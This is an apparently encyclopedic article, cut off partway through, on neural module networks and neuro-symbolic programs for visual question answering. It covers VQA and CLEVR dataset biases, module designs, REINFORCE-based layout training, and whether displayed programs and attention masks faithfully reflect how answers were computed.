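# Neural module networks and neuro-symbolic programs as inspectable visual reasoning

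## Visual question answering and what it means to inspect an answer

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about a given image. For a question such as "How many bikes are there?", a system returns a word or a short phrase. Most early systems were end-to-end models, which are single neural networks trained to go straight from image and question to answer, with no named steps in between. Between about 2016 and 2019, several research groups built systems that first turn the question into a short program of named steps, such as "find the spheres" and "look to the right of them", and then run the program on the image. In a neural module network, each step is a module, a small neural network with a name and a fixed type of input and output. In a neuro-symbolic system, the steps are written code that operates on a list of detected objects. In both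 kinds of system, a person can read the program and look at what each step produced, but it is harder to determine whether those steps produced the answer.

### How the first networks worked

*Visual Question Answering*, a survey by Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016), describes a recipe that most early systems shared. The image goes through a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over the picture in many layers. Researchers take a network already trained to name objects, remove its last layers and use the activations beneath them as a feature map. In *CLEVR*, for instance, Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016) turned each 224-by-224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid with 1,024 numbers in each cell, which nobody can read directly. The question goes through a recurrent network, which takes one word at a time and updates a single list of numbers after each, so that the final list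 represents the whole sentence. A last stage combines the image and question and picks an answer, usually from a fixed list of common ones.

Many systems added attention. The network uses the image and the question together to compute a weight for each grid cell, instead of summarising the whole picture at once. If *v*ᵢ is the list of numbers in cell *i* and *a*ᵢ is its weight, with the weights adding up to one, the answer stage receives the sum of all the *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ. The weights can be laid over the image as an attention mask, which is brighter where the weights are larger. The mask shows a person where the features came from, but not what the network then did with them.

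### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first large test set, with 204,721 photographs and 614,163 questions about them. Crowdworkers wrote the questions under instructions to stump a "smart robot", and ten other workers answered each one. An answer given by *n* of the ten scores min(*n*/3, 1), so it counts as fully correct if at least three people gave it. People score 83.30%. The team's best network scored 57.75%, and nearly the same network without the image scored 50.39%. People without the image scored 40.81%, on a slightly different split of the test questions. The network without the image presumably did better than they did because it had seen which answers tend to go with which words in this dataset.

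A model could often guess the right answer from the wording of the question alone. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and that always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. The workers who wrote the questions could see the photograph, so they asked about clock towers mostly when there was one in it.

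Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested how far networks depended on such habits. They fed in progressively longer fragments of each question and found that a plain convolutional and recurrent network had reached its final answer by the halfway point for 40% of questions. For 56% of the questions that occur with at least 25 different images, this network gave the same answer on at least half of the images. A network with attention did this for fewer questions (42%), but it more often settled on its final answer by the halfway point (49%). Repeating answers did not lower accuracy. When the plain network gave the same answer for just over half the images, its accuracy was 56%, slightly above its overall 54%.

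Goyal and colleagues tried to fix the data by asking workers to find, for each question, a similar photograph with a different answer. This worked for about 78% of the questions, and the enlarged set became VQA v2. The strongest of the three networks they tested had scored 60.36% on the old questions but scored 54.22% on the balanced ones. Retraining it on the same amount of balanced data raised its score to 56.08%, and retraining it on the full set, about twice as large, raised it to 59.14%. Guessing was now less effective, but the networks were as opaque as before. A wrong answer could come from a missed object, a misunderstood question or a bad inference, and nothing in the network showed which.

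### Test sets that come with their steps

Researchers who wanted to study reasoning turned to artificial scenes, where they could control what each question required. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the SHAPES dataset for the first module network. It pairs 244 questions, such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?", with 15,616 images of simple coloured shapes. Every answer is yes or no, and always giving the more common answer scores 63.0%.

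CLEVR, by Johnson, Li and colleagues, is much larger, with 100,000 rendered images and about a million generated questions. Its name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. Each scene holds three to ten cubes, spheres or cylinders, which are large or small, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, and in one of eight colours. Each object is left of, right of, behind or in front of the others. Each question has a ground-truth program, which the question generator ran on a record of the scene to get the answer. The generator discards ill-posed questions, such as those that refer to "the cube" when several fit, and degenerate ones, where part of the description is unnecessary because, for example, the scene has only one cube.

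*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) reports that people answer 92.6% of CLEVR questions correctly. A recurrent network that never receives the image gets 47.0% right, and a network with two rounds of attention gets 69.8%. In the original CLEVR tests, every network scored close to the 50% expected from guessing on questions that compare an attribute of two objects.

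A variant, CLEVR-CoGenT, tests new combinations of familiar attributes. Condition A limits cubes to four colours (blue, brown, gray and yellow) and cylinders to the other four (cyan, green, purple and red). Condition B swaps the two palettes, and spheres can be any colour in both conditions. When the CLEVR team trained the attention network on A, its accuracy on the colours of cubes and cylinders was 85% in A but 51% in B, because it had learned to associate each shape with its usual colours.

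Two further datasets use photographs. For *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) used 113,018 photographs with scene graphs, which are human annotations of the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. From these they generated about 22 million questions, each with its program. A balanced selection of 1.7 million questions makes guessing less effective. People score 89.3% on GQA. The best network they tested scored 54.06%, and one that received only the question scored 41.07%.

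In *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs*, Suhr, Zhou and colleagues (2018) had people write the language for NLVR2 as well. Workers saw four pairs of similar photographs and wrote a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of the other two, such as "There are two trains in total traveling in the same direction." A system must label each of the 107,292 combinations of sentence and image pair true or false. The same sentence appears with both labels, so the words alone are not enough to determine the answer. The procedure produces sentences and labels but no programs.

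### One question worked by hand

A small scene in the style of CLEVR makes the steps concrete. It has four objects, here in order from left to right.

| Position | Shape | Size | Material | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cube | small | rubber | yellow |
| 2 | sphere | large | metal | gray |
| 3 | sphere | small | metal | green |
| 4 | cube | large | rubber | blue |

The question is "What color is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?" There are two cubes, so the mention of the sphere is needed, and only one of them stands to its right. In CLEVR's notation the program runs from the inside out:

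```
query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube,
  relate(right, unique(filter_size(large,
    filter_material(metal, filter_shape(sphere, scene())))))))))
```

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scene` | all four objects |
| 2 | `filter_shape(sphere)` | gray sphere, green sphere |
| 3 | `filter_material(metal)` | gray sphere, green sphere |
| 4 | `filter_size(large)` | gray sphere |
| 5 | `unique` | gray sphere, now as a single object |
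| 6 | `relate(right)` | green sphere, blue cube |
| 7 | `filter_shape(cube)` | blue cube |
| 8 | `unique` | blue cube, as a single object |
| 9 | `query_color` | blue |

The program generator turns the question into such a program, and the executor runs it. Generating the program is a form of semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into logical expressions, which language researchers had long used to query databases. An expert layout is a correct program that the dataset or a parser supplies during training.

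The executor can be written code or a set of neural modules. Written code needs a scene table like the one above, and building that table requires an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the objects in an image and classifies what is in each box. A drawback, as Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Question Answering*, is that a system built on a detector has two stages, which developers cannot train together end to end. An executor made of neural modules needs no table. Its version of step 2 takes in the feature map and outputs either an attention mask that is bright over both spheres or another feature map.

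Often nobody has written down the correct programs, and the system has to learn from right answers alone, under answer-only supervision. Ordinary training then meets an obstacle. It works out how a tiny change in each weight of the network would change the error, but a program contains either `right` or `left`, and there is no tiny step from one to the other. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, replaces the missing calculation with trial and reward. The generator gives every program *z* a probability π(*z* | *q*), where *q* is the question. The system draws one program at random according to these probabilities, runs it and receives a reward *r*, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then moves the generator's weights in the direction

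(*r* − *b*) ∇ log π(*z* | *q*),

where *b* is a baseline, commonly a running average of past rewards. A program that did better than the baseline becomes more probable and one that did worse becomes less so. The method is noisy, because each draw tries one program out of a great many. It is also indifferent to how the answer came about. In the scene above, a program that looks to the right of the *small* metal sphere also ends at the blue cube, and earns the full reward.

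### Program, outputs, mechanism

One can inspect the program, the intermediate outputs and the inner workings of each module. The program shows how the system interpreted the question, so it is easy to spot a `relate(left)` where the question has "to the right of". But the program holds no information about the image. That information is in the intermediate outputs, such as the mask after step 4, which should be bright over the gray sphere and dark elsewhere. The inner workings depend on the type of executor. In a symbolic executor, step 4 is a line of code that compares a table entry with the word "large", which anyone can check completely, whereas in a neural executor it is a set of learned weights, a black box inside the readable program. A neural module's name guarantees little about what it does. Andreas and colleagues call labels such as `cat` "a notational convenience". Nobody builds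 the module to recognise cats, and if it learns to, it does so through training.

Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) describes transparency as the opposite of a black box, meaning that a person understands how the model works. A whole model can be transparent if a person could step through its computation in reasonable time, and its parts can be transparent if each has its own meaning. Lipton contrasts this with post-hoc explanation, which gives reasons for an output without revealing the mechanism. *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues, 2019) describes how such explanations can mislead. If an outside knowledge base supplies the explanation while a separate network supplies the answer, the explanation describes what the network should have learned, which may be unrelated to what it did learn.

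In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the computation that produced the output. People's approval is evidence only of plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming a model is faithful because its designers call it interpretable by construction. (GQA's "plausibility" score applies to answers instead, so red counts as a plausible color for an apple but purple does not.) Module-wise faithfulness, which researchers began to measure in 2020, is narrower. It is the degree to which each module's output matches the operation the module is named for, judged against human annotation.

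Suppose a module network answers "blue" to the running question and displays the correct program, but its `filter_size(large)` module is faulty and selects the small green sphere. The answer is still correct because the blue cube is the only cube to the right of that sphere, so a person who reads only the program will wrongly believe that the filtering step worked. Looking at the masks would expose this fault, but not a fault in how the last module uses its mask. In many designs, that module also receives image features, so it could ignore a perfect mask and output the color of whichever cube is furthest right. The program and masks would then look plausible, but neither would accurately show how the network arrived at "blue".

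Such lucky scenes are common enough to affect scores. Johnson, Li and colleagues removed functions from each CLEVR program to find the shortest version that still gave the same answer on that image, which they called the effective question. This reduces the running example from nine functions to five, roughly "What color is the cube that is to the right of something?", and removes the large metal sphere entirely. On questions about an object's attributes, the accuracy of the networks they tested showed no clear relation to full program length, but it fell as the effective question grew longer. A right answer to a question with a long program is therefore poor evidence that the system carried out every step.

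A mask in the right place is better evidence, though still weak. Hudson and Manning measured how much of a network's attention fell on the region that a GQA question or its answer refers to. Their best network put 82% of it there and still got 46% of the questions wrong. The share was only 43% with grid cells instead of detected objects, so the score also depends a good deal on how the image is divided.

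Changing the scene or the question can expose faults even when the original answer was correct. If we move the blue cube between the two spheres, the correct answer is still "blue", but the system with the faulty size module now looks to the right of the green sphere, where there is no cube. The system that reports the color of the cube furthest right still answers correctly, but it fails when we change the question. Asked for the color of the cube to the *left* of the large metal sphere, it again answers "blue", although that cube is yellow.

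## 2015–2016: networks assembled from a parsed question

Jacob Andreas, Marcus Rohrbach, Trevor Darrell and Dan Klein, at the University of California, Berkeley, built the first neural module network in 2015 and published a revised account, *Neural Module Networks*, at a computer vision conference the next year (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016). Their system has a set of small networks and connects some of them into a larger one for each question. Answering "Where is the dog?" requires finding the dog, as does "What color is the dog?", and naming a location, as does "Where is the cat?", so a system that can find dogs and name locations should be able to reuse both skills.

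### The five types of module

The modules exchange three kinds of data: the feature map of the image, attention masks, and labels, which are probabilities over the possible answers. Each type of module has a separate instance for each word it handles, so `attend[dog]` and `attend[red]` have the same design but different weights.

| Module | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `attend` | image | mask | `attend[dog]` should be bright over dogs |
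| `re-attend` | mask | mask | `re-attend[above]` should shift the bright region upward |
| `combine` | two masks | mask | `combine[and]` should keep what is bright in both |
| `classify` | image and mask | label | `classify[color]` should name the color under the mask |
| `measure` | mask | label | `measure[is]` should test whether anything is bright |

An `attend` module calculates the brightness of each grid cell by multiplying the cell's numbers by a list of weights specific to the module's word. A `re-attend` module passes the whole mask through two layers, the first with 32 units and the second as large as the mask. It never receives the image, so it can only move brightness around. In the conference version, according to Feng's slides *Neural Module Networks*, `classify` averages the image features under the mask and passes the average through one more layer. That version also renames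 `attend`, `re-attend` and `classify` as `find`, `transform` and `describe`.

The values in these masks do not have to add up to one, unlike the attention weights in most networks of the time. A mask can be dark everywhere if there is no dog, and its total brightness can grow with the number of dogs. `measure` depends on this because its only input is the mask, which it uses to determine whether something exists or how many there are.

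### From the question to a layout

The layout depends only on the question. The system first runs the Stanford Parser, an existing program that marks the grammatical dependencies between words, such as which noun an adjective belongs to. The system then keeps the dependencies near the question word, reduces words to their base forms ("kites" to "kite", "were" to "be"), and drops words such as "the". The question "What color is the truck?" becomes `color(truck)`. A question that relates two objects becomes a nested expression, such as `is(circle, next-to(square))` for "Is there a circle next to a square?"

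Fixed rules then assign a module to each node of this small tree. A leaf, which has nothing beneath it, becomes an `attend` module. A node in the middle becomes `re-attend` if it has one input and `combine` if it has two. The root becomes `measure` for a yes/no question and `classify` for any other.

Parsing can simplify a question drastically. For example, "What is standing in the field?" becomes `what(stand)`, which omits the field. Anyone who reads the layout can see the omission, which is an advantage over a network that ignores the field without any visible sign. But the modules cannot repair it. Wu and colleagues point out in their survey that the parse fixes the structure of the network, so the system cannot recover from a parsing error.

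### "Is there a red shape above a circle?"

For this question, Andreas and colleagues give a layout of five modules:

```
measure[is](
  combine[and](
    attend[red],
    re-attend[above](attend[circle])))
```

Suppose the image is a three-by-three grid with a green circle in the center, a red square directly above it and a red triangle in the bottom left corner.

| Step | Module | Input | Intended result |
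|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `attend[circle]` | image | bright in the center |
| 2 | `re-attend[above]` | mask from step 1 | bright at top center |
| 3 | `attend[red]` | image | bright at top center and bottom left |
| 4 | `combine[and]` | masks from steps 2 and 3 | bright at top center |
| 5 | `measure[is]` | mask from step 4 | "yes" |

If the red square were in the top left corner instead, the masks from steps 2 and 3 would not overlap, so step 4 would produce a dark mask and the answer would be "no". The word "shape" has no module because everything in these images is a shape.

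The table gives the intended results, but nothing in the design guarantees them. Andreas and colleagues printed the masks their trained network produced for one question of this kind, and the bright regions were where the names suggest. This is encouraging, but they selected the example and did not measure how often the masks were right.

### Training from answers alone

Every layout ends in a module that outputs probabilities over answers, so each assembled network can be trained like any other. If *w* is the question, *x* the image, *y* the right answer and θ all the weights of all the modules, training looks for the θ that maximizes

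Σ log *p*(*y* | *w*, *x*; θ)

over the training examples. The error at the answer flows back through `measure`, `combine` and the rest, and adjusts each of them a little. Nobody tells `attend[circle]` where the circles are.

Using the same module in many networks pushes it towards picking out circles. Its weights are also used in the layout for "What color is the shape right of a circle?", so a module that picked out squares would cause errors in both networks. In a talk called *Learning to compose neural networks for question answering*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues say that "module specialization is driven entirely by context."

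That pressure presumably varies in strength. In SHAPES, the dataset of simple colored shapes, eight module instances make up 164 layouts, so each is used in many combinations. The photographs of the VQA dataset require 1,995 instances, among them `attend[llama]`, and a module for a rare word has few chances to make errors that training can learn from. Such modules also receive few updates, so the team used a training method that adapts the step size for each weight separately.

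### What was new compared with semantic parsers

Earlier semantic parsers also turned questions into structured expressions, but ran these as fixed logic over a database. Malinowski and Fritz made one of the first attempts at visual question answering by combining such a parser with a program that divides the image into regions. Wu and colleagues note that their method needed hand-defined predicates and relied heavily on accurate image segmentation.

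The talk by Andreas and colleagues compares three ways to execute the running example. In the first, a programmer writes the steps by hand: `red` filters a database on the color column, `above` replaces each object with its upper neighbor, and `exists` checks whether any objects remain. In the second, learned classifiers decide whether each object belongs to a set. The third, the module network, replaces these yes-or-no decisions with real numbers, so a cell can belong to the set of red things to degree 0.9. Its structure is still symbolic, but its steps pass continuous values to each other.

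If a detector misses a blurry circle, a logical program continues with an empty set and answers "no", but in a module network a faint patch in the mask can still influence later steps. Continuous masks also allow training to work backwards from the answer, which it cannot do through a hard yes-or-no decision. However, the operations lose their guaranteed meaning. In a database, "and" is an intersection, but the network's `combine[and]` is a learned function that could have turned into a union, and a person has to look at its outputs to find out.

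### Choosing among candidate layouts

The hand-written rules produce one layout per question, right or wrong. The paper behind the talk, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016), introduced the dynamic module network, which learns to choose from a short list. It still starts from the Stanford Parser. It collects the nouns, verbs and prepositional phrases attached directly to the question word or to a form of "to be", and turns each into a fragment. An ordinary noun or verb becomes a `find` module, a proper noun becomes a `lookup` module that points to a known entry, and a prepositional phrase becomes a `relate` module on top of a `find`. The system then forms subsets of the fragments, joins each subset with `and`, and puts either `describe` or `measure` on top. "What cities are in Georgia?" should end up as

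```
(and find[city] (relate[in] lookup[Georgia]))
```

with an answering module above it. According to Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, the list has three to ten candidates.

A small network scores each candidate layout using a recurrent network's encoding of the question and a list of the modules in the layout. The system converts the scores to probabilities and samples one layout. It runs only that layout in each training step, because running a layout on an image takes much more compute than scoring it. The modules in the layout then learn from the answer by backpropagation, and the scoring network learns by REINFORCE, with the log-probability of the right answer as its reward. Since some candidates leave out part of the question, a layout that ignores "above a circle" can earn a good reward whenever the shorter question has the same answer.

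The second paper also changed the modules. Instances of one type now share most of their weights and differ only in a vector for the word, so words with similar meanings, such as "state" and "province", can end up with similar vectors. If *h*ₖ is the mask's value in cell *k* and *w*ₖ is the list of image features there, `describe[i]` computes

softmax(*A* σ(*B* Σ *h*ₖ*w*ₖ + *v*ᵢ)),

where *A* and *B* are the shared weights, *v*ᵢ is the word's vector, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The new `and` simply multiplies its input masks cell by cell. The new `exists` looks up the largest value in the mask and decides from that number alone.

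These changes made the system easier to inspect in one respect and harder in another. The formula for `and` guarantees something close to an intersection, which training cannot turn into a union. But `relate` is harder to trust than `re-attend` was, because it also receives the image. It gets the old mask only as the average features under it, so it has the circle's location only if those features encode position. The module was designed this way so that it would also work on databases, which have no above or below.

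### Results

The first module network scored 90.6% on SHAPES. A conventional network given the same questions and images scored 65.3%, barely above the 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. Andreas and colleagues then trained the module network without any questions that need six modules. Accuracy on those longest questions rose from 85.2% to 89.7%, and the overall score became 90.8%, the figure that later papers quote. Modules trained in shorter layouts evidently still worked in longer ones. Hu and colleagues report that the network used the dataset's own correct parses on SHAPES, even during testing, so these scores don't show how well the parser works.

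On photographs, the advantage was small. Hu and colleagues list VQA accuracies of 57.3% for the first network and 57.9% for the dynamic one, while the second paper reports 58.7% and 59.4% on another portion of the test questions. In both comparisons, learning to choose a layout added less than a percentage point. A network with ordinary attention and no modules scored 58.9%. The layouts were also very simple. The second paper's best VQA results used only `find`, `and` and `describe`, with no `relate` step, so the visible reasoning consisted of finding one or more things and describing the place where they overlap.

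Choosing the layout mattered more for GeoQA, a set of 263 questions about American geography that uses a database instead of images. On a version that distinguishes "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?", the dynamic network scored 42.9% and the fixed one 35.7%. The talk also includes two GeoQA failures that a person can trace by inspecting the layout. When asked for some beaches in Florida, the system answered "yes" because it had put `exists` at the top of the layout. When asked which beach city there is in Florida, it had a correct layout but returned nothing, so the error was in a module.

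The parser often failed on CLEVR's long generated questions. Johnson and colleagues ran it on ten random CLEVR questions, and for four of them, including "The tiny cube has what color?", it returned only the default fragment `(_what _thing)`. For "What material is the big purple cylinder?" it produced fragments for "big" and "purple" but none for the cylinder. Hu and colleagues therefore trained the first module network on expert layouts derived from CLEVR's own programs. Even with a correct layout for every question, it scored only 72.1%, against 68.5% for a network with attention. Nearly all of the gain came from questions that compare an attribute of two objects, where it scored between 74% and 81% and the attention network scored close to chance. On questions about the color of a single object, it scored 68.9%, against 81% for the attention network.

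### A path around the modules

Besides the layout and the masks, the system includes a recurrent network that receives the full question but never the image, and the final prediction draws on both this network and the modules. In the 2015 version, the modules and the recurrent network each produce probabilities over the answers, and the system takes a weighted geometric average of them, with weights that depend on the question and the image. In the conference version, Feng's slides show the recurrent network's output added to that of the top module before two further processing steps. The dynamic network adds two scores for each answer, one from the modules and one from the question, which in the authors' words "allows the question to influence the answer directly".

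Andreas and colleagues gave two reasons for adding the recurrent network. First, the parser discards grammatical cues that affect the answer. It turns both "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" into `what(fly)`, though the first should be answered "kite" and the second "kites". Second, the recurrent network supplies common-sense expectations. If the image is poor, "brown" is a sensible guess for the color of a bear and "green" is not.

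The first reason is fairly harmless, since the modules could still find the kite while the recurrent network chooses the word's ending. The second encourages the guessing that makes VQA scores hard to interpret. When the system displays `classify[color](attend[bear])` with a mask covering the bear and answers "brown", the mask may have had no effect on the answer.

The first paper's VQA results give some idea of how much each side contributed. The question-only scores come from an earlier recurrent network built by the dataset's creators.

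| Accuracy (%) | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 78.2 | 35.7 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| Modules only | 69.4 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 42.7 |
| Modules and question | 77.7 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 54.8 |

On their own, the modules did worse than a network that never receives the image. Adding them to the question network did not help on yes/no questions, and Andreas and colleagues suspected that the `measure` module had overfitted to peculiarities of the training examples. But on "other" questions, which ask for things like objects and colors, the combined system beat the question-only network by almost 13 points, so the modules must have contributed information from the image. The SHAPES result is also hard to explain by guessing, because the conventional network had the same questions to guess from and gained almost nothing.

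To test models when answer patterns learned from the training data no longer help, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the VQA questions so that each type of question has different common answers in training and testing. For "What sport", the most frequent answer is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. The module network's accuracy fell from 54.83% to 29.64% on VQA v1, and from 51.62% to 27.47% on the balanced VQA v2. On VQA v1, a question-only network fell from 48.23% to 20.16%, and a network with two rounds of attention fell from 55.86% to 26.88%. The module network thus went from slightly behind the attention network to slightly ahead of it, but still lost almost half its accuracy.

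Agrawal and colleagues suggested that the recurrent network may be the cause, since it can store the common answers to each type of question. That is plausible, but they did not test the module network without it, and the modules could have learned those answers on their own. Each instance of `classify` has its own weights and learns only from the questions that use it, so an instance that handles questions about sports can learn to favor "tennis" whatever the mask shows. Removing the recurrent network would not prevent this.

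## 2017: learning the program from questions and answers

In 2017, two groups replaced the parser with a recurrent network that learns to produce the layout. Hu and colleagues, including Jacob Andreas and Marcus Rohrbach, built the End-to-End Module Network. Johnson and colleagues, at Stanford and Facebook, built a system that later papers call PG+EE, after its program generator and execution engine.

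Both systems have to learn which modules a question needs and what each module should do at the same time. A correct layout gets no reward while its modules still produce noise, and a module can't learn a consistent function while the layouts that use it are random. On CLEVR, both teams got around this by first training on some of the dataset's own programs.

### Layouts as sequences

The End-to-End Module Network generates a layout much as a translation system generates a sentence. One recurrent network, the encoder, processes the question word by word. A second, the decoder, outputs the layout one module name at a time, giving a probability to every module that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen names gives *p*(*l* | *q*), the probability of the whole layout *l* given the question *q*. Unlike the dynamic module network, which chose from a short list of layouts,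 this decoder can produce any layout.

A layout is a tree, but the decoder outputs a list. The team therefore writes layouts in reverse Polish notation, in which every operation comes after its inputs. For example,

```
eq_count(find(), and(find(), find()))
```

becomes `find, find, find, and, eq_count`. The list needs no brackets, because one can run it with a pile of masks. Each `find` adds a mask to the pile, `and` takes the top two off and puts their intersection back, and `eq_count` compares the two that remain. The running example, about the color of a cube beside the large metal sphere, would become `find, relocate, filter, describe`.

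These names contain no words from the question. A single `find` module replaces all the separate `attend` modules, and the decoder supplies the words through soft attention. At step *t*, it gives question word *i* the weight

αₜᵢ = softmaxᵢ(*v*ᵀ tanh(*W*₁*h*ᵢ + *W*₂*h*ₜ)),

where *h*ᵢ is the encoder's state at that word, *h*ₜ is the decoder's state at that step, and *v*, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are learned. The module then receives Σ αₜᵢ*w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the list of numbers that represents word *i*. In the example above, one would hope to see `find` weight "large metal sphere", `relocate` weight "right", `filter` weight "cube" and `describe` weight "color".

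All the intermediate results are masks, so a person can look at them. `find` multiplies the image features in each cell by the word features and reduces the product to one number. `relocate` does the same but also multiplies by the summed image features under the incoming mask. `and` and `or` have no learned parameters, since they take the smaller or larger of two values in each cell. `filter` runs a new `find` and combines it with the incoming mask through `and`, so it can lower values in that mask but not raise them. `exist` and `count` receive only a mask, while `describe` and `compare` also use the image features.

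### The policy gradient

To train this system from answers, Hu and colleagues use the REINFORCE method in a form that covers the generator and the modules together. Let θ stand for all the weights in both. Let *L̃*(θ, *l*) be the loss on one question when layout *l* arranges the modules, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Training should reduce the average loss over the layouts that the generator might produce:

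*L*(θ) = Σ *p*(*l* | *q*; θ) *L̃*(θ, *l*),

where the sum runs over all layouts. The weights θ affect both factors, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇*L* = Σ [*L̃* ∇*p* + *p* ∇*L̃*].

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many layouts. But ∇*p* equals *p* ∇log *p*, so *p* can move outside the brackets:

∇*L* = Σ *p* [*L̃* ∇log *p* + ∇*L̃*].

This is now an average over layouts drawn according to *p*, so the team can estimate it by sampling. They draw one layout per question, run it, and use the value in the brackets as the estimate.

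The second term, ∇*L̃*, is ordinary backpropagation through the assembled network. It trains the modules and the word weights αₜᵢ, which vary smoothly. The first term is needed only for the choice of module names. Gradient descent on this term makes a sampled layout less likely when its loss is large.

The first term lowers the probability of even good layouts when they are sampled, because the loss is never negative. Training therefore subtracts a baseline *b*, a moving average of recent losses, and uses (*L̃* − *b*) ∇log *p*. Suppose one layout gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.3. Their losses are 0.22 and 1.20, and if both are equally common, the baseline is about 0.71. Sampling the first makes *L̃* − *b* equal to −0.49, which raises that layout's probability, while sampling the second makes it +0.49, which lowers that layout's probability. Subtracting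 *b* does not bias the gradient estimate, because Σ *p* ∇log *p* = ∇Σ *p*, which is zero since the probabilities always add up to one. A small extra term favors spreading probability across layouts, so the generator keeps trying new ones.

### With and without an expert

Trained this way from scratch, the network scored 96.19% on SHAPES, against 90.8% for the first module network with its correct parses. But the layouts published from this run do not match their questions. For "Is a circle below a square?" the network produced `exist(relocate(find()))`, which has no separate step for finding the circle. For "Is a square left of right of a green shape?" it produced `exist(find())`, a single search for a question with two spatial relations. Unless the network was guessing, the remaining modules or the image network beneath them must have done the work of the missing steps. Anyone who read these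 layouts as explanations would be misled, even though the network was usually right.

On CLEVR, training from scratch gave 69.0% accuracy, about the same as the attention network's 68.5%. Hu and colleagues then tried behavioral cloning. Hand-written rules convert each CLEVR program into an expert layout, keeping only the steps whose results can be masks and replacing each function with the closest module. Training then jointly reduces −log *p*(*l*ₑ | *q*), which falls as the expert layout *l*ₑ becomes more probable, and the answer loss when the modules follow *l*ₑ. In a second stage, they drop the expert and use policy gradient to search for better layouts.

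| CLEVR accuracy (%) | All | Count | Color of one object | Compare sizes | Compare colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 69.0 | 55.1 | 74.0 | 50.1 | 53.9 |
| After cloning | 78.9 | 63.3 | 80.2 | 89.4 | 52.5 |
| After further search | 83.7 | 68.5 | 84.8 | 92.6 | 82.8 |

When trained from scratch, the network never learned to compare two objects and scored close to chance on those questions. Cloning the expert layouts fixed this for sizes but not for colors, where accuracy stayed at 52.5% until the second stage. Hu and colleagues take the later improvement as a sign that the expert layouts were not optimal. But the first module network scored 74.4% on color comparisons with the same expert layouts, so the layouts cannot fully explain the lower score. The second stage also trained the modules for longer, which may have mattered as much as any change of layout.

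The search changed some layouts. One question was whether a small cylinder and "the object right of the green cylinder" have the same material. The cloned layout passed the output of `relocate` straight to `compare`, and the network wrongly answered "yes". The search added a `filter` between the two, which removed brightness from areas of `relocate`'s output without any object, and the answer became "no". Someone who knew only the question would not expect this extra step.

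Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, list the End-to-End Module Network's overall accuracy as 88.8% instead of 83.7%, almost certainly a copying error. The same row gives 68.5%, 84.9%, 85.7%, 90.0% and 88.8% for the five question categories. These average 83.6%, and the overall figure repeats the last of them, for comparing attributes. Hu and colleagues give an expected accuracy of 83.6% on the validation questions for the model they released with their code. Two later papers, *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs* (2018) and *Structure Learning for Neural Module Networks* (2019), also report 83.7%.

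The VQA dataset of photographs includes no programs, so the Stanford Parser supplied the expert layouts, which the network needed only during training. The network reached 64.9% accuracy after cloning and search, compared with 57.9% for the dynamic module network. About a third of that gain came from better image features, which raised the cloned version's score from 61.9% to 64.2%. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, which had no modules, scored 64.7% with the same new features.

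### A `find` module that used the word "right"

Hu and colleagues printed the word weights for a question about whether a blue cylinder is made of the same material as a big block "on the right side of the red metallic thing". The layout has two `find` steps, one for the blue cylinder and one for the red metallic thing. The second `find` step also put weight on "right", which belongs to the later `relocate` step.

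The team suggests this happens because, if a later step will look to the right of the red thing, the red thing is probably in the left half of the picture, so `find` can concentrate its search there. The module can do this because each cell's features include its horizontal and vertical position. Hu and colleagues present the behavior as a strength of soft attention, since no conventional analysis of the sentence would assign that word to `find`.

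The shortcut can also mislead anyone inspecting the network. The module's name and place in the layout suggest that it finds red metallic things, but it may be finding red metallic things that are likely to have something to their right. The two descriptions agree on most scenes but could differ when the red thing is near the right edge and the block is even further right, or when the scene has a second red metallic thing on the left. The shortcut also makes the step depend on what comes after it, which modular design was supposed to avoid. In this case, the word weights revealed the problem, which the layout alone would not have shown. The printed weights accurately record which words went into the module, because it receives only a weighted sum of word vectors and a word with no weight adds nothing to that sum.

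### Identical modules that pass feature maps

Johnson and colleagues also train an encoder and decoder to produce programs, but they write the programs in prefix order, with each function before its inputs. The running example would start with `query_color` and end with `scene`. Each function takes a fixed number of inputs, so the system can rebuild the tree from the list. The system fills any gaps with `scene` if the list ends too early and discards leftover functions if the list is too long. Every program the generator produces can therefore run, even if it is incorrect.

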